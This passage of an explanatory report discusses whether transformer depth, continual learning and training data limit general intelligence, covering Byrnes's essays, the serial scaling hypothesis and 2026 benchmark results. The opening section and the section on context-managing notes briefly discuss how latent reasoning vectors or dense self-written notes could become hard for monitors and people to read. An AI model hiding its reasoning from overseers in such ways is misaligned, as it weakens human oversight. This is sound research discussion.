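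To test which assumption is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues removed all but the few most likely tokens from the vectors. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests when they kept eight tokens per position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Most of the likely tokens were guesses at nearby parts of the final text. Monitoring programs also got about as much information from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

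The lower figure is therefore plausible for this model, but it depends on the model building its vectors by mixing token embeddings, which keeps them close to words. Ordinary looped transformers and Coconut don't have this restriction. Engels and colleagues warn that other architectures, or extensive reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to interpret. Reading each draft is also not enough to explain how the model reached its answer, because a later word in the draft can change an earlier one.

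### What is known about frontier models

Engels and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier systems still reason in written text, one token at a time. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception because its layers are partly looped. The comparison with GPT-4's depth doesn't show how often those layers repeat, whether they repeat more on harder problems, or how much of Astra's performance comes from them.

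Outsiders can check the design of an open model but not of a closed one, so a closed model may use loops or latent feedback even if its company has never mentioned them.

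## Does general intelligence need something transformers lack?

A transformer's limited serial depth matters only if general reasoning needs more. In 2020 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, gave reasons to think it does. He was writing about GPT-3, which has 96 layers, and was so unsure of the essay that he almost deleted it.

### Searching for an explanation

Byrnes started from the idea that people understand things by searching for a generative model, a mental model that could have produced what they see. His simplest example is a program that recognizes handwritten digits. It contains ten models, one for how people draw each digit. Given an image, it checks how well each model explains it and picks the best one. Byrnes thinks the brain does this with a vast collection of models that it can combine, such as its models of "purple" and "jar".

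A search like this gives better results the longer it runs. Someone looking for a camouflaged animal may see nothing for a minute and then suddenly find it. Generative models are also easier to learn than rules that go directly to an answer. An inventor who wants a better microscope can imagine an arrangement of lenses and lasers, work out what it would do, then try another. A rule that went directly from the requirements to the right arrangement would be almost impossibly complicated.

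Byrnes supposed that a transformer learns to approximate this search, and that each layer can do about one round. His first main objection was that the number of layers limits the search, so a network that reproduces the first 100 milliseconds of a brain's search can't keep going when a problem is hard. His second was that the network needs many examples to build a new concept into its weights. He doubted that a model trained on text with only one good explanation of quantum capacitance, a concept from physics, could use the concept properly, let alone invent it.

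In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes combined the two objections in one example. Inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many of which make sense only to someone who already has the earlier ones. A person stores each insight in memory and builds on it, but a transformer has to fit the whole chain into its layers unless someone trains the insights into its weights. Byrnes didn't know how many layers an insight takes, but at three layers each, a 93-layer network would manage 31. He imagined a person who notices a hint of an insight in the model's output, writes 20 paragraphs that rely on it, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the process. He also thought that adding recurrence might change everything.

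Several readers disagreed with Byrnes's claim that neural networks can do some kinds of computation only very inefficiently. His example was tree search, in which a program explores possible moves and replies. The pseudonymous writer gwern answered that a larger network with more training can play as well without search as a smaller one does with it. Byrnes narrowed the claim to say that any particular architecture does some computations inefficiently. Another reader pointed out that people are terrible at multiplying matrices in their heads and still count as generally intelligent. A third suggested letting the model use the page as a scratch pad and pass hard calculations to ordinary programs.

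Today's systems do both, and written steps remove the 100-millisecond limit because a model can write down a hypothesis, test it and try another for as long as its context lasts. Written steps don't obviously answer the objection about new concepts. In 2023 Byrnes added a note to the essay saying readers should not assume he still agreed with all or even most of it, but he has kept returning to that objection.

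### Simpler than division?

A forum writer called porby looked at the same limits in 2022 and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Porby argued that GPT-3 can't divide very large numbers in a single pass, because a pass takes constant time, yet it could write dialogue and working code. Porby suggested that the kind of intelligence we care about might be a simpler algorithm than integer division, while conceding that this isn't literally true, since a generally intelligent system should be able to divide. But if a constant-time step already captures so much of what people call intelligence, the rest may need less serial computation than people had supposed.

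Division is a poor example because it is in TC0, so GPT-3's trouble with it isn't evidence that the model had too few layers. Tracking five cups would have been a better example.

The dialogue and the code also came from hundreds of passes, each of which could read the tokens from earlier ones. porby also noted that when a text advances in small steps, each step requires less computation, and expected developers to exploit this. We can still infer that most tokens people write need few dependent steps beyond what is already on the page. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of wide and deep networks supports this inference, but neither that comparison nor the dialogue and code provide much evidence about the rare tokens at which a writer has a new idea.

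### Problems that have to be done in order

Whether important problems need many dependent steps is partly a mathematical question. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that for many of these problems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more serial computation. They illustrate the difference by comparing a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work but in which each blank depends on others.

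Their definition uses the classes TC^d, in which circuit depth can grow as (log n)^d. A problem is parallel if it belongs to any of these classes and inherently serial otherwise. They assume, as most theorists do, that some problems in P are inherently serial.

This definition sets a much higher bar than the theorems about a single pass. Tracking five cups and deciding whether a path links two points both count as parallel, although a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't do either for inputs of every length. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit counts as serial if the assumption is right.

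The hypothesis names four kinds of inherently serial problem: cellular automata, the mechanics of many bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. The case for cellular automata is the clearest. In Rule 110, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. It becomes 0 if the three cells (left neighbor, itself, right neighbor) read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

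00010 → 00110 → 01110 → 11010

Rule 110 consists of only eight such cases, yet it is computationally universal. Predicting a cell many rows later is as hard as any problem in P, so a predictor probably can't skip most of the rows in between. Predicting mechanical systems can be just as hard, since billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can imitate a computer. Liu and colleagues constructed decision-making problems in which even choosing an approximately optimal action is inherently serial.

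Liu and colleagues' case for mathematical questions is weaker. They note that a school word problem resembles a circuit, because each quantity depends on earlier ones, and that evaluating arithmetic circuits is among the hardest problems in P. But a school problem has only a handful of steps, and if each intermediate result feeds into just one later step, the whole calculation is a formula, which a parallel machine can evaluate in few rounds. The hypothesis also concerns the hardest cases and exact answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases or get close enough. A physicist, for instance, can use a formula to find where a thrown ball will land without calculating its path moment by moment.

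They also cite Aggarwal and Welleck's finding that, on four mathematics tests, one longer chain of thought beat a majority vote over several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In another experiment they cite, a network with eight layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers of width 4,096. These results show that serial computation was the better use of resources for those networks, but they don't rule out an efficient parallel method.

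The hypothesis does not rule out a generally intelligent transformer. Liu and colleagues list written steps, recurrent networks and repeated layers as ways to solve serial problems. They leave out diffusion models whose network is confined to TC0, at least when the output has a fixed size. Such a model refines its answer over many steps, but its error shrinks so fast that a constant number of steps gets close enough, and further steps add no useful depth.

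### With and without paper

People also need to write down intermediate steps to solve long serial problems. Someone asked for the thousandth row of Rule 110 would need paper, and most people pencil notes into a hard Sudoku. The working definition of general intelligence used here allows any number of intermediate tokens because it would be unfair to require a transformer to do in a single pass what a person can do only with notes.

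People still have an advantage over a model that must write out its reasoning, because they can think silently for an hour without putting each step into words. They often use paper because their working memory is small, not because the brain has run out of steps. The advantage would matter most for thoughts that are hard to put into words, and nobody knows how much of human reasoning depends on them.

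Byrnes thinks paper matters even less. He says that a student who fills a notebook over several weeks also changes her brain, and that this change lets her understand the notebook.

### A textbook from an unknown field

Byrnes is more confident in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) than in his 2020 essay. He predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, even with better training and tools. As evidence that some other algorithm could, he cites the human brain, since people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He doesn't argue for the prediction in that essay, and says he could be wrong.

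Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a system that does. Its example is a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights after every few moves. A transformer is trained to predict the program's moves over a million steps of learning, and then its weights are frozen. Byrnes agrees that the transformer could copy how the program plays at the levels of skill it has seen. But to keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers inside the network. One reader stated more precisely that a pass through D layers can imitate at most about D successive updates, however long the text is.

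Byrnes adds that 10,000 passes with a chain of thought would make no difference. Too little depth can't be the reason, because 10,000 passes through 93 layers make 930,000 layers in a row. Memory is a better reason, because a model that copied the learning process literally would have to write out the new weights, and a single full update to a network with a million weights would take on the order of a million tokens. But a model might not need to copy the process literally. A player who writes "the ball speeds up after the fourth hit" has recorded a useful lesson in a few tokens.

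In the discussion, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to test whether such notes are enough. A model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. On every pass, the model has only its layers and unchanged weights to make sense of the books, and any notes it has written are more text to decode.

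Another reader replied that the model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that later passes would quickly form a usable idea of a matrix. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing so. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text can make up for too few layers.

Findings on trained networks give each side some support. The eight-layer network had stored the facts about Ann's teacher and Bob's boss, but it couldn't combine them because the second fact was stored below the layers where it was needed. A concept that takes 40 layers to build from a definition would likewise be available only above layer 40. But a model can use a concept without rebuilding all of it at every token. For example, it could find an eigenvector by writing out equations, and it would need only the relevant rule for each line. It is less certain that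 the model would choose useful lines to write. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

The same reader also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as new as linear algebra was to its inventors, because models already know statistics, computer science and machine learning. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* doesn't dispute this, and Byrnes warns against concluding from his argument that language models can't reach superintelligence.

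### Learning that lasts

More depth wouldn't make learning last. A looped transformer with frozen weights retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, just like an ordinary transformer. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which most current systems lack on their own. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares these systems to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories.

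Opinions differ on how serious this is. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that developers wouldn't solve within the next few years, and Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said his company had some evidence that it was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) still described continual learning as the next question for the field, and noted that researchers mostly treat it as a problem of managing the context.

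Managing the context means deciding what the model keeps, summarizes or looks up again. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training a model to write notes for its later self and scoring it on how well it then does on similar and dissimilar tasks. A penalty for length would keep the notes short. Its author had not tried this and warned that the notes might become too dense for people to read.

The alternative is to change the weights. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for a language model, with no further training. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, which he expects to produce new ways of thinking that build on each other, as a person's learning does over 20 years in a career. Developers also train new models partly on what went wrong with old ones. In that sense a series of models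 learns from experience, though no individual model does and people do much of the work.

How much this matters for general intelligence depends on the task. If everything a newcomer has to learn fits into a long prompt, a model can do the task for as long as it has the prompt. The knowledge needed for a trade that takes years to master doesn't fit, and much of it has never been written down.

### Data, practice and the world

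People learn from far less text than models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, or roughly 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out what people see and do, and whatever evolution built into their brains. It also covers only training, and a trained model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. But it supports Byrnes's view that a model needs many more examples to get new knowledge into its weights than a person needs to learn the same thing.

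Some knowledge isn't in any text. Herbie Bradley and Patel have each made a version of the argument that most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice with. Simulations help only where someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded. A program can check a proof or run software, but a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. This objection concerns the available data, so it would apply to a network of any depth.

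In late 2025, Sutskever told Patel that language models were inadequate at generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He was puzzled that they did so well on tests and so much worse in practical use. He suspected that the cause was the way companies use reinforcement learning, or poor choices of training data. He expected that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they could do. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that something important, which he did not publicly identify, would still be missing.

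This differs considerably from his 2023 argument that predicting text well means understanding the reality behind it. The two positions can both be true if current training produces good predictors that fall well short of the ideal. One possible explanation for his puzzle is that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* rejects this explanation and argues that the models still lack necessary abilities, although Patel expects AGI within a decade or two.

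Yann LeCun goes further, calling language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence, as quoted by the French outlet Alliancy in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that a machine should learn how the world works mainly from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to plan. Scott Alexander notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that LeCun objects to language models but still thinks deep learning may lead to AGI. The critic Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will have to be combined with something else.

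Alexander's reply accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new approach, and asks how long one would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted for a years will last at least t more with this probability:

P = a / (a + t)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so by this rule there is an even chance that an equally important advance arrives within nine years, and a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. The rule is crude, and it assumes that a successor will come. It undermines the inference that general intelligence is far off if language models can't reach it, but it gives no reason to think that LeCun is wrong about language models.

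### The record of 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The Chinese outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), reported that the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and later solved the last one that no AI had solved. This disproves the prediction that a fixed number of layers would keep such systems from solving problems this difficult. It doesn't show what a model can do in a single pass, because Astra writes out its reasoning and runs some of its layers more than once.

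ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Sutskever's concern. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% among leading models around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On September 3, Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

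On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% score is the like-for-like comparison with other models. The higher score suggests that a system with good software for managing its context can learn an unfamiliar game almost perfectly without changing its weights. That is evidence against the strong claim that such systems can't learn anything new after training. But a game has few rules compared with linear algebra, and we can't tell from the scores how much the developers had trained their models on similar games.

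Long software tasks show a similar pattern. METR estimated a task length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is at the limit of what METR considers its tests able to measure reliably. Tasks this long normally involve getting to know unfamiliar code. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes had already argued that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do eight-hour tasks by recombining what they knew. He may be right, but this argument makes his claim harder to test, because almost any success could count as recombination.

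He offered a clearer test in March 2026, when he wrote that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames in mathematics. FrontierMath can't settle this because it scores only answers. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model and warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. A proof of an open problem is better evidence than a correct number, but mathematicians will need time to judge whether any of the manuscripts contain ideas others can build on.

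AI agents are still weak at research on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the model already has successors. In September, Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully.

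We can't tell from any of these results what training on prediction alone can achieve, because the systems also learned by reinforcement, wrote out their steps and in many cases used tools. Developers also changed several of these things at once. So we can't use the results to test Sutskever's claim that greater scale alone would not be enough, or LeCun's claim that a different kind of training would work better.
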